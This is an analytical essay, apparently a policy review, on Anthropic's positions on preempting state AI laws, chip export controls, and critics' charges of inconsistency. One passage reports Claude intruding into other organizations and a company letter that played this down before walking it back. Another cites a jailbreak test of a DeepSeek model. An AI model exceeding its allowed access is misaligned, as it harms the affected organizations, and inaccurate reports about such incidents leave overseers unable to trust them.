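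But the federal regime that would replace the state laws was too weak to meet Anthropic's condition. The June framework had suggested government standards for evaluators, a rating system and possibly licensing. Under the October draft, evaluators would only have to register and certify their own qualifications. In remarks that Mowshowitz reproduced, Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, argued that by Anthropic's own June standard the draft should not have overridden any state law. He also thought it was weaker than some existing state laws in how it handled internal use and in the types of risk it covered.

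Anthropic could present the draft bill as a translation of its framework because the framework offered lawmakers a range of enforcement options, including the requirement to go to court. But choosing one of those options is not enough to satisfy the condition for preemption, which refers to the *strongest* measures.

If Calvin is right that the draft would stop state courts from halting a model, the draft also fits poorly with the framework's protection of state legal claims, because victims could sue only for compensation after a disaster.

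The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts proposal a few weeks earlier. If Massachusetts had passed its requirement for outside evaluations, the draft would probably have overridden it.

When Cimino promised to revise the draft, he said Anthropic still wanted preemption to be "scalpel-like". According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino's explanation for including preemption at all was largely political, in that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law unless it also limits regulation somewhere.

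On November 30 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a clearer position, asking for a federal law that would set minimum requirements and leave states free to pass stricter ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also asked for more from Congress than Anthropic had in June, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a more capable new model to improve future ones. In October Anthropic had offered a weaker federal law along with broad preemption.

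### One national standard or state experiments

Bullock makes the best case for a national standard. He argues that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security, the federal government will have to do most of the regulating, because it has far more money, expertise and experience in writing technical rules than any state. It can't build the capacity to regulate AI in a few months, so it should start before an emergency. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for auditors and reject safety frameworks that contain nothing useful. Bullock concedes that the department might not try very hard under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who has generally been skeptical about AI safety.

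This is a strong argument for federal regulation but a much weaker one for preemption, because Commerce could write rules for auditors while Illinois and New York kept their own.

Industry groups argue for preemption more directly, on grounds of cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, with about $561 billion of that coming from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

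The figure also covers all AI laws, most of which are unrelated to catastrophes. The frontier laws apply to a handful of large companies, and Bullock describes the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois as substantially identical. A company can probably satisfy all three with much the same documents. Compliance would cost more if states started requiring different tests or gave conflicting instructions, which is a good reason for Congress to settle technical details that states handle differently.

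The best argument for letting states experiment is that it has already worked. CSIS described the states as laboratories of democracy, and the Great American AI Act copied some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. States have also acted while Congress has not, and a state legislature can usually correct a bad rule faster than Congress could.

The comparison of states to laboratories is limited because a company sells the same model in every state. An audit that Illinois requires also protects people in Texas, so nobody can compare the two states afterwards to find out whether the audit helped. In practice the strictest large state may set the rule for the whole country, which safety advocates welcome. Companies can fairly object that voters elsewhere had no say in it, but this objection is weaker while Congress declines to set a rule of its own.

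### The price of preemption

Few of the parties reject preemption completely, but they want very different things in return.

| Party | Terms |
|---|---|
| White House | A "minimally burdensome" national standard |
| Ball | Transparency rules and a three-year pause on state rules |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | A federal law at least as strong as the strongest parts of its framework |
| Bullock | Strong federal rules that replace only the matching state rules |
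| Trahan and Amodei, November 2026 | A federal floor that leaves stricter state laws alone |
| Bores | No limits on future state laws |

Bullock thought an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community would support the Great American AI Act, or at least stay neutral, if it clearly replaced only the state frontier laws. He expected child-safety advocates to soften their opposition as well, since their laws would stay in force. He made this prediction before most of the summer's incidents became public, and safety advocates have since become less willing to compromise.

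Other opponents would be harder to satisfy. The ACLU warned that the June draft could block privacy and anti-discrimination rules as well as safety laws. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter".

The midterm elections weakened the case for making large concessions. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both houses of Congress and took full control of six more state governments. Supporters of a federal floor will therefore have more votes in January, and states may pass stronger laws while Congress negotiates. But Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a Trump veto on their own.

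## Strict chip export controls alongside lighter rules at home

Anthropic has been much less worried about giving officials too much power over chip sales. Since January 2025 it has urged Washington to stop American firms from selling advanced AI chips to China, and to require many other countries to get permission before buying large numbers of them. Amodei has presented export controls and transparency laws as parts of one strategy, though they work in nearly opposite ways.

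### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. A company that wants to ship a controlled chip to China has to apply for a license, which BIS can grant, refuse or limit with conditions.

Since 2023 a performance score has largely determined which chips need a license. BIS calculates it by multiplying the operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, well above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia designed a slower chip for China, the H20, which scores about 2,400. The H20 is weak at training models but good at running finished ones, so the score understated much of its value.

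In January 2025 the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world through the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or the diffusion rule. It put countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, China and other adversaries could buy almost none, and the countries in between (Tier 2) faced caps. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule also regulated where buyers could install the chips and how they had to secure them. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

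Other controls cover the machines that make chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and the Netherlands has barred it from selling them to China since 2019. China can still buy many of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

Export control is therefore a form of licensing. A seller cannot legally send a controlled chip abroad until an official approves the sale, so if the official does nothing, the chip stays in the United States. A rejected seller has little recourse, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies.

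### What Anthropic has asked for

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to American ones at a much lower reported cost. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls had become more important, while many people concluded that they had failed. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, so DeepSeek's costs were roughly what one would expect. Companies spend such savings on smarter models, so demand for chips keeps rising.

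Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could get that many chips, it would have such systems too, and might pull ahead by devoting more of them to military uses. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would lead, at least for a while. He therefore wanted the government to ban H20 sales as well.

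In March, Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025) reported that Anthropic had called the H20's exemption a loophole. The following month, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) urged the administration to keep the diffusion rule and called a global licensing requirement "crucial". It recommended several changes:

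- Tier 2 countries could buy more chips if they had good security or signed agreements with the United States to prevent smuggling. Countries at high risk of smuggling would have to sign before hosting data centers with more than 50,000 American chips.
- Tier 2 buyers could order fewer chips without a license than the existing limit of about 1,700 H100s.
- BIS would get more money and staff for enforcement.
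- The government would restrict exports of some model weights.

The 1,700-chip limit shows why Anthropic worried about shell companies. An order of that size cost about $40 million and did not count toward a country's cap. Thirty shell companies ordering just under the limit could have bought about 50,000 H100s without official review. DeepSeek reportedly had that many chips, though some of DeepSeek's were less powerful.

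The administration began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025, then reversed itself in July. On December 2, Anthropic's head of national security asked a Senate subcommittee to keep the much faster H200 out of China too. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) predicted that relaxing the controls would come to look like "strategic folly". On December 8, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales. In his next essay, in January 2026, Amodei wrote that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party, as Quartz reported.

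By June Amodei was looking to Congress, and he called two bills, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, a good first step. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the White House had added provisions on Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centers.

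The MATCH Act would ban sales of DUV chipmaking machines to anyone in China and restrict five Chinese chip companies by name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules before Washington applied its own to their companies. A later version of the bill gave them eight months.

By December 4, congressional leaders had cleared both bills and a third against chip smuggling for inclusion in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the bills had changed very little in the final negotiations.

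### The charge of inconsistency

Chhabra's testimony shows the contrast most clearly. He asked for stringent, binding controls on chips and chipmaking tools, and asked Congress to consider barring Chinese companies from using American models. For American developers, he proposed "voluntary standards" that would urge them to test models before release and publish system cards. This was not Anthropic's whole position, since it also wanted a federal transparency law at the time. But that law would still have allowed an American company to release a model it knew to be dangerous, while Nvidia would have needed permission to sell even one H100 chip in China.

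The diffusion rule also fits badly with Amodei's general advice that governments should "intervene as surgically as possible" and impose the least burden that will work (quoted in Frazier, *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, 2026). The rule was broad, capping chip sales to most of the world's countries. Oracle's *America Last* (2025) called it "incomprehensible and unworkable", but Oracle rents out computing power abroad and stood to lose business.

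Anthropic had also warned against writing technical details into statutes, because legislatures are slow to correct them. The MATCH Act would write such details into law. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the bill would make it almost impossible to change controls that agencies normally set.

Anthropic's best answer is that the Trump administration had already changed its mind about the H20 and allowed the H200. If officials cannot be relied on to keep a control, it makes sense to put it in a statute. Anthropic's draft AI bill also limited what officials could do without a judge, so both positions reflect some distrust of the executive branch. But distrust of lenient officials is also a reason for binding rules at home.

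### Why chips might deserve stricter rules

Chips are much easier to regulate than models. A few companies make them, inspectors can count them, and BIS can calculate a chip's performance before anyone buys it. Nobody has an equivalent way to calculate whether a model is safe. An export official also only has to decide whether a chip is too powerful for a particular buyer, not whether it will cause a disaster.

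This is a good reason to begin with chips, but the history of the controls weakens Amodei's argument against early standards for models. The first limits, set in 2022, let Nvidia sell China the H800, a modified H100. BIS banned it a year later, and Nvidia responded with the H20. The rules repeatedly left gaps, as Amodei would have predicted, but an agency could revise them, and he took the revisions as proof that the controls were "working and adapting". A model regulator with similar powers might also be useful, even with imperfect standards.

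The United States also has no direct authority over Chinese developers. It can order OpenAI to test a model, but can influence DeepSeek mainly by limiting its chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argued that this matters for safety because only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. It cited a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is a reason for Washington to control chip exports even if it regulates American developers well, but it doesn't explain why those developers should face lighter rules.

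Amodei's other defense is that export controls preserve options. The government can lift a control later, but it cannot get back a million chips already in Chinese data centers. Controls could also help with an international compute cap, because governments would know more about where the chips are. The argument about preserving options is sound, but it applies at least as well to open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Advocates of approval before release make the same argument about irreversible harm.

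### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Amodei predicted in January 2025 that smuggling would stay fairly small. He thought a company could hide $1 billion of purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips would be physically hard to smuggle.

The known cases are mostly consistent with this. Anthropic's 2025 comment cited a scheme that sent 53,000 banned chips to China through South Korea for $12 million. That is about $226 a chip, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100, so these cannot have been leading AI chips. Anthropic also cited a woman who hid processors in a false pregnancy bump, but those were ordinary Intel computer processors. Nvidia dismissed such stories as tall tales. The larger cases are harder to dismiss. Singapore prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers with Nvidia chips. American prosecutors later charged a co-founder of the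 server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Those servers would hold at most about 100,000 H100s at about $23,500 a chip, the price implied by Anthropic's figures.

Amodei said much less about Chinese companies renting chips abroad. American export law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use, so a Chinese company can train a model in Malaysia without smuggling anything. Anthropic's May 2026 paper cited a report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models this way in Southeast Asia. In October, Aqib Zakaria, a co-host of ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, estimated that China had Chinese-designed chips equal to about a million H100s and could use the equivalent of almost another million through foreign data centers. The United States had the equivalent of more than 30 million.

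If these rough figures are right, China already has access to nearly the "millions" of chips that Amodei hoped to deny it. But co-host Jordan Schneider thought the United States still had a tenfold advantage in the worst case. The controls seem to have been better at preserving America's relative lead than at keeping China below a fixed number of chips.

### China's lag and its chip output

Amodei judged in January 2025 that DeepSeek's model was close to American models 7 to 10 months older. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead. By these uncertain estimates, more than three years of broad chip controls had not produced a growing lead.

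Anthropic blamed smuggling, rented chips and the distillation of American models. It thought closing these loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic may be right, but its explanation makes the policy hard to test, because supporters can credit the controls if the gap is wide and blame loopholes if it is narrow.

The Chinese companies provide better evidence. DeepSeek's founder named the embargo on high-end chips as the company's main constraint and thought Chinese developers might need up to four times as much computing power to match American results. Anthropic also cited Epoch AI's finding that the computing power used to train leading models was growing fivefold a year in the United States but only threefold in China. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute grows by two-thirds every year. But Epoch dated the Chinese slowdown to late 2021,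 almost a year before the broad controls of October 2022, so those controls cannot have started it.

The controls on chipmaking tools have more visible effects. Anthropic cited a forecast that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that, according to industry insiders, only about 40% of the advanced chips China makes with older machines are usable, compared with the usual 80%.

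But China has been stockpiling DUV machines. By one estimate it has at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023. A guest on ChinaTalk thought if China kept importing them at the recent rate, it could approach or even match American chipmaking for AI within a decade. Tighter controls would also encourage China to make its own chipmaking tools. Domestic suppliers' share of tool sales there has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter.

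The value of the MATCH Act therefore depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it comes by 2028, as Anthropic expects, a Chinese tool industry that matures in 2035 will matter little. If it comes much later, the ban may have helped to create a competitor that no longer needs ASML. The ban would also keep China from expanding its production of 28-nanometer chips, which requires new DUV machines. China makes about two-thirds of the world's supply of these chips, which go into cars and household electronics. When the Senate added the bills to its defense package in July, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

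### Does a lead buy time or speed up a race?

Some safety advocates object to the goal of leading at all. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, argued in 2024 that nobody would win a race to superintelligence, because nobody knew how to control it. Anthropic told Washington in its diffusion comment that the first country to build powerful AI will gain "a decisive strategic advantage". That claim gives the US government a reason to hurry, and it may do the same for the Chinese government, which can also read the comment.

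Anthropic replies that close competition makes companies skip safety work, so a comfortable lead should make everyone more careful. It now rejects the word "race" because there is no finish line, though Chhabra had told the Senate that "the race is ours to lose".

The reply is plausible only if someone uses the lead for safety. In January 2025 Amodei described another use for it, in which American AI systems would help build smarter ones and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. A country cannot slow down and extend its lead at the same time. Anthropic's closest competitors are also American. Under its 2026 scaling policy, Anthropic would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor, and keeping chips from DeepSeek does not put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI. Amodei's later plan to pace the frontier addresses this by asking American companies to slow down together. Without such an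 agreement, chip controls mostly give developers more time to keep competing with one another.

### Commercial motives

Nvidia has an obvious interest in selling chips abroad. In 2025 it led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, against the GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers buy AI chips before Chinese ones. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the bill detrimental to the United States.

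Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made a less self-interested case that the controls might speed up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use their chips more efficiently, while costing American companies sales. Anthropic answers that finding such improvements takes many experiments, which also need chips. American companies can also copy published techniques and apply them to far more hardware.

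Anthropic also stands to gain from export controls. It has complained that American developers cannot get enough chips, and every chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China is one that an American company might buy. Chinese models also compete with Claude, often at lower prices. Still, money is probably not Anthropic's only motive. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere in the world, though this also made distillation harder. That November, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and two weeks later Chhabra asked the Senate to block one of Nvidia's most valuable exports.

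### What the June 2026 proposals changed

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic supported a power to stop a dangerous model, which removed the starkest part of the inconsistency. The table compares the framework with export controls and with Anthropic's 2025 proposal.

| | Advanced chips for China | Models, July 2025 outline | Models, June 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| If officials do nothing | No sale | Release | Release |
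| Outside review | Before the sale | None required | Regular, but not before every release |
| Power to stop the product | Yes | No | Yes, after certain violations |
| Protection in court | Very limited | Officials must sue for penalties | Fast appeal, or a judge's approval first |

Export officials still have much more freedom than Anthropic would give a safety agency. They can refuse a license based on their own judgment of the danger, which the June framework would forbid the agency from doing. That same month, Anthropic learned how broad this freedom is when the government used export controls against Anthropic's models.

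In November, Amodei asked for companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. This comes closer to the rules for chips, because a company would have to hold back even if no official acted. But the wait would end automatically, whereas a chip can't be exported until the government grants a license.

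## Criticism of Anthropic's lobbying from AI safety advocates

Anthropic lobbied for chip controls that Nvidia, one of its own investors, opposed. Many AI safety advocates doubt that it would lobby as hard for a law that held back its own models. This worries them because Anthropic is known as the company that takes the dangers of AI seriously, so legislators may assume it has already asked for everything safety requires.

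### The seat at the table

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top." The company builds some of the best models in the world and shows that strong safeguards don't ruin the business, which makes it harder for rivals to reject such safeguards. Leading in AI is also supposed to give Anthropic access to policymakers in Washington. As Hashim describes the theory, the company can use that access to argue for laws that match the danger. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) reported that Amodei hoped the company's growing size would help him influence the industry's direction.

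Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who was then its head of policy, testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June 2025. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he said that the United States could win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning would not be enough unless it also got safety right. Someone who wants a pause would welcome the second point but might think the first made the race harder to stop.

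Some evidence supports the theory. Anthropic adopted a safety framework in 2023, other large developers had similar ones by 2025, and California then made them compulsory. A strong model can also help a company gain access to the government. Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon in March 2026, but in April Mowshowitz, in *AI #165*, thought the company and the White House were on track to get along again, partly because of Anthropic's Mythos model. Such access doesn't guarantee influence, however, as in June the government restricted two of Anthropic's models and showed the company almost none of its evidence.

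### Whether Anthropic's preferences become the limit

Critics accept that Anthropic takes part in policy discussions but object to what it asks for. Legislators often settle between the positions they hear. If the company best known for warning about AI asks only for disclosure, a legislator may conclude that disclosure is the most any sensible person wants. Anthropic can therefore limit the law without opposing any stricter bill.

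Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* made a similar argument in January 2026. Amodei had criticized people who called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, as well as "doomerism", by which he meant a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. Mowshowitz thought Amodei was "narrowing the window of potential actions" and making people who were more worried look unreasonable. Amodei later defended Anthropic's modest requests as all that had seemed possible, but a company that takes part in policy discussions helps to shape that perception.

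The argument fits 2024 better than 2026. California's legislators adopted many of the changes Anthropic wanted to SB 1047, but by September 2026 several members of Congress were asking for much more than Amodei. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reported that Ro Khanna responded to the pacing essay by demanding a ban on self-improving AI and criminal penalties for developers. Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that he could turn off his models. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the country had a federal regulator.

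None of these demands had become law by November, so Anthropic might still be limiting what passes. But OpenAI and Google opposed the Massachusetts proposal that Anthropic supported, and Trump has been hostile to binding rules. Anthropic's moderate position probably matters most when a bill is close to passing and its sponsors need at least one developer to call it workable.

### Jack Clark and the RAISE Act

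In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, and Clark criticized it on social media. He thought its definitions were too vague and that its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would produce many unnecessary reports. He also complained that a company might not get a chance to correct a faulty safety plan before the state enforced the law. He wrote that state laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency" and that ideally the country would have a single rule. His most disputed claim was that the state could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies.

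Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, called parts of this misleading. The bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing for their final training runs. He said courts typically saved the largest fines for severe violations. Financial companies already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents, and the bill required only a short initial report. Bores thought the law would be "effectively toothless" if companies could correct violations first and only the attorney general could enforce it.

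Bores was right about small companies. A start-up with little revenue could in principle spend $100 million on training, but only after raising a great deal of money. Clark's other complaints were ordinary objections to the drafting, and he did not say outright that Anthropic opposed the bill. Three months later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which gives companies no grace period, and in December it welcomed a revised RAISE Act that kept the 72-hour deadline. Either those objections mattered less to the company than Clark had suggested, or the other changes to the bill outweighed them.

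### What critics know and what they infer

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, included the RAISE episode in a much longer case against Anthropic. He argued that its leaders had broken or quietly dropped commitments and had lobbied against strong laws while appearing to support oversight. He concluded that employees should stop trusting the company unless its governance improved. Much of his evidence is public, but his claims about motives are mostly inference. The table separates evidence from inference for three of his charges and two later ones.

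| Subject | On the record | What critics infer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Anthropic asked to remove checks on cloud customers | Amazon, an investor that sells cloud computing, influenced the request |
| RAISE Act | Clark warned of a risk to smaller companies | He knew the warning was false |
| Early investors | Moskovitz thought Anthropic had a policy of not pushing the frontier; in 2024 it released a model that did | Amodei made a promise and broke it |
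| Pause pledge | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 | The company will drop other promises under pressure |
| Draft federal bill | Commerce would need a judge's order to stop a model | Anthropic mainly wants to protect itself |

The dispute about early investors is typical. Amodei may have made a promise, spoken loosely or changed his mind. Some employees said that holding back had been a priority at the time but never a commitment. At least one other person who talked to Amodei in 2022 had the same impression as Moskovitz, which makes it less likely that Moskovitz simply misunderstood him. Whatever happened, the dispute gives legislators a good reason to prefer written duties to a company's assurances.

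Some readers who shared Samin's concerns disliked his approach. One thought he was trying more to lower trust in Anthropic than to find out what had happened, since company leaders sometimes have to change their minds. Another found it implausible that the leadership was secretly maximizing profit, because Anthropic employs many people like those who quit OpenAI in protest.

A company can favor itself without any conspiracy. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, considered its efforts genuine, The Straits Times reported. He said his colleagues believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. Someone who believes this may sincerely oppose a rule that would let a rival get ahead.

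### Yoshua Bengio's advice to leave

On October 8, 2026, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published an open letter to researchers he had trained or influenced. Bengio (2026) advised those who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He granted that employees have far more information and resources than the public, but he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He also doubted that governments would regulate in time, even though the companies were asking them to.

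If Bengio is right, Anthropic's involvement in policy discussions has done more harm than good. He is not a neutral adviser, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and wrote that groups like it lacked "people like you". His advice could also make Anthropic's lobbying worse, because if the employees most worried about catastrophe leave, those who remain will probably press the company less to support strict laws. But people who leave can criticize Anthropic more freely, as Coxon did.

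### The accusation that Anthropic wants too much regulation

Anthropic's opponents on the other side of the debate also think it is acting out of self-interest. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to serve itself. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. He was replying to a post in which Clark described AI as a real and mysterious creature, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025).

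In a statement that month, Amodei said Anthropic shared goals with the administration and would work with people of any political views, but would stand up for the policies it believed in. He answered the charge more fully in August 2026 in an exchange with the investor Gavin Baker. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tried to propose rules that would slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. He cited SB 53's treatment of smaller companies, and said Anthropic's preferred way of pacing frontier development would restrict only the best models while others caught up. According to The Indian Express, Sacks replied that wealthy industry groups often persuade governments to write the rules they want.

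That does happen, but Amodei's examples answer the complaint about start-ups fairly well. They are less convincing for developers of open-weight models and for large companies just behind the leaders, which would face many of the same duties with less money. In July 2026 dozens of technology companies urged Washington not to restrict open models, and Anthropic did not sign their letter. Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Sacks and others accused Anthropic of lobbying to hamstring Chinese competitors. Amodei denied this, saying that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that he wanted mandatory safety testing for both open and closed models before release. Such testing would probably be harder on open models, because their developers cannot monitor users or fix safeguards after release. Mandatory testing is a reasonable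 safety policy, and it would also help Anthropic's business.

Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right. A company that already tests its models extensively would gain from a law that made its rivals do the same, and would lose from one that let officials stop its models easily. It would therefore want more regulation than Sacks does and less than the safety advocates do. Anthropic's 2025 proposals fit this pattern well, though its support in 2026 for frequent outside evaluations in Massachusetts fits less well.

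### Political money and the fight with the Pentagon

Infobae reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion, which is 50,000 times the $40 million it gave Public First Action. Although those gifts cannot pay for election campaigning, they can free up other donors' money for it.

Anthropic's gifts are risky mainly because they make enemies. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it chose Bores as its first target. According to a journalist whom Mowshowitz quoted, Meta put $65 million into politics but later took back $25 million, which left $40 million, the same amount as Anthropic's two gifts.

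The conflict with the Pentagon put much more money at risk. Anthropic had opposed the use of AI for surveillance, and the government's response threatened its business with defense contractors. Albergotti's *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job* (2026) reported that the White House was looking for a way to calm the dispute until a memo leaked in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and Trump. Amodei apologized and said the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views".

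The episode is strong evidence that Anthropic will risk a great deal for a principle. But Anthropic was defending its right to set terms for its own models, which is different from letting a regulator set them.

### Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin

In October 2026 Calvin, one of the harshest critics of the leaked bill, listed nine things about Anthropic that troubled him. Four were about speed, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on accelerating AI research. Two were about weaker commitments, namely the dropped pause pledge and a compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Amodei's reply.

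The rest were about politics. Besides the leaked bill, Calvin cited Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place" and a letter it had sent to Congress about Claude's intrusions into other organizations. Anthropic had blamed misconfigured tests and said the incidents were not best understood as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back. The letter may be the most troubling item, because Congress relies heavily on companies to report their own failures accurately.

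Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the three political episodes better. He called the first four items ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, and defended the weaker commitments as necessary flexibility. But he argued that the costly things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year far outweighed Calvin's list:

- It supported SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed.
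- It had Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, which he thought probably cost much of a lead of several months.
- Its filters against biological weapons block so many legitimate questions that competitors advertise their looser ones.
- It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control.

These look like real sacrifices. Mowshowitz agreed that they were costly, though he thought that other considerations had left Anthropic no choice in several cases. The filters and the delayed release are good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety. But they were decisions about its own products, so they are weak evidence that it wants anyone else to have the power to require such sacrifices.

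Anthropic publicly asked for stronger provisions in SB 53, but outsiders cannot easily check how hard it pushed for them in private.

Amodei's defense also depends on the race to the top, which he said works far better if the company is at the frontier. By that reasoning, almost anything that keeps Anthropic ahead is good for safety, including a $500 billion computing deal. The theory would be more convincing if Anthropic said in advance what would count as failure, such as rivals no longer copying its safeguards.

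### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be a record of Anthropic's private lobbying, including its comments on draft bills and its reasons for each change. If Anthropic asked for as much in private as in public, Amodei's account of SB 53 would be easier to believe. The leaked draft suggests that it asked for less, because the draft was weaker than the strongest options in the framework Anthropic had published.

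If Anthropic asked for modest laws only because stronger ones were not politically possible, it should have asked for more once the politics changed. The attack on Hugging Face made stricter laws more popular in July, yet Anthropic was still circulating its weak draft in the autumn. Amodei asked for much more in November, but only after weeks of criticism and an election in which supporters of regulation did well.

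Anthropic's lobbying will face a harder test over the waiting period that Amodei now wants before a new model helps to improve its successors. The wait would be expensive for Anthropic, where Claude already leads about a quarter of AI development work. The company also went public in November, and its shares fell below their offering price within about a week, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). If Anthropic fights for the wait in a bill that could pass, and accepts it without weakening the rest of the bill, its lobbying will be much harder to explain by self-interest.
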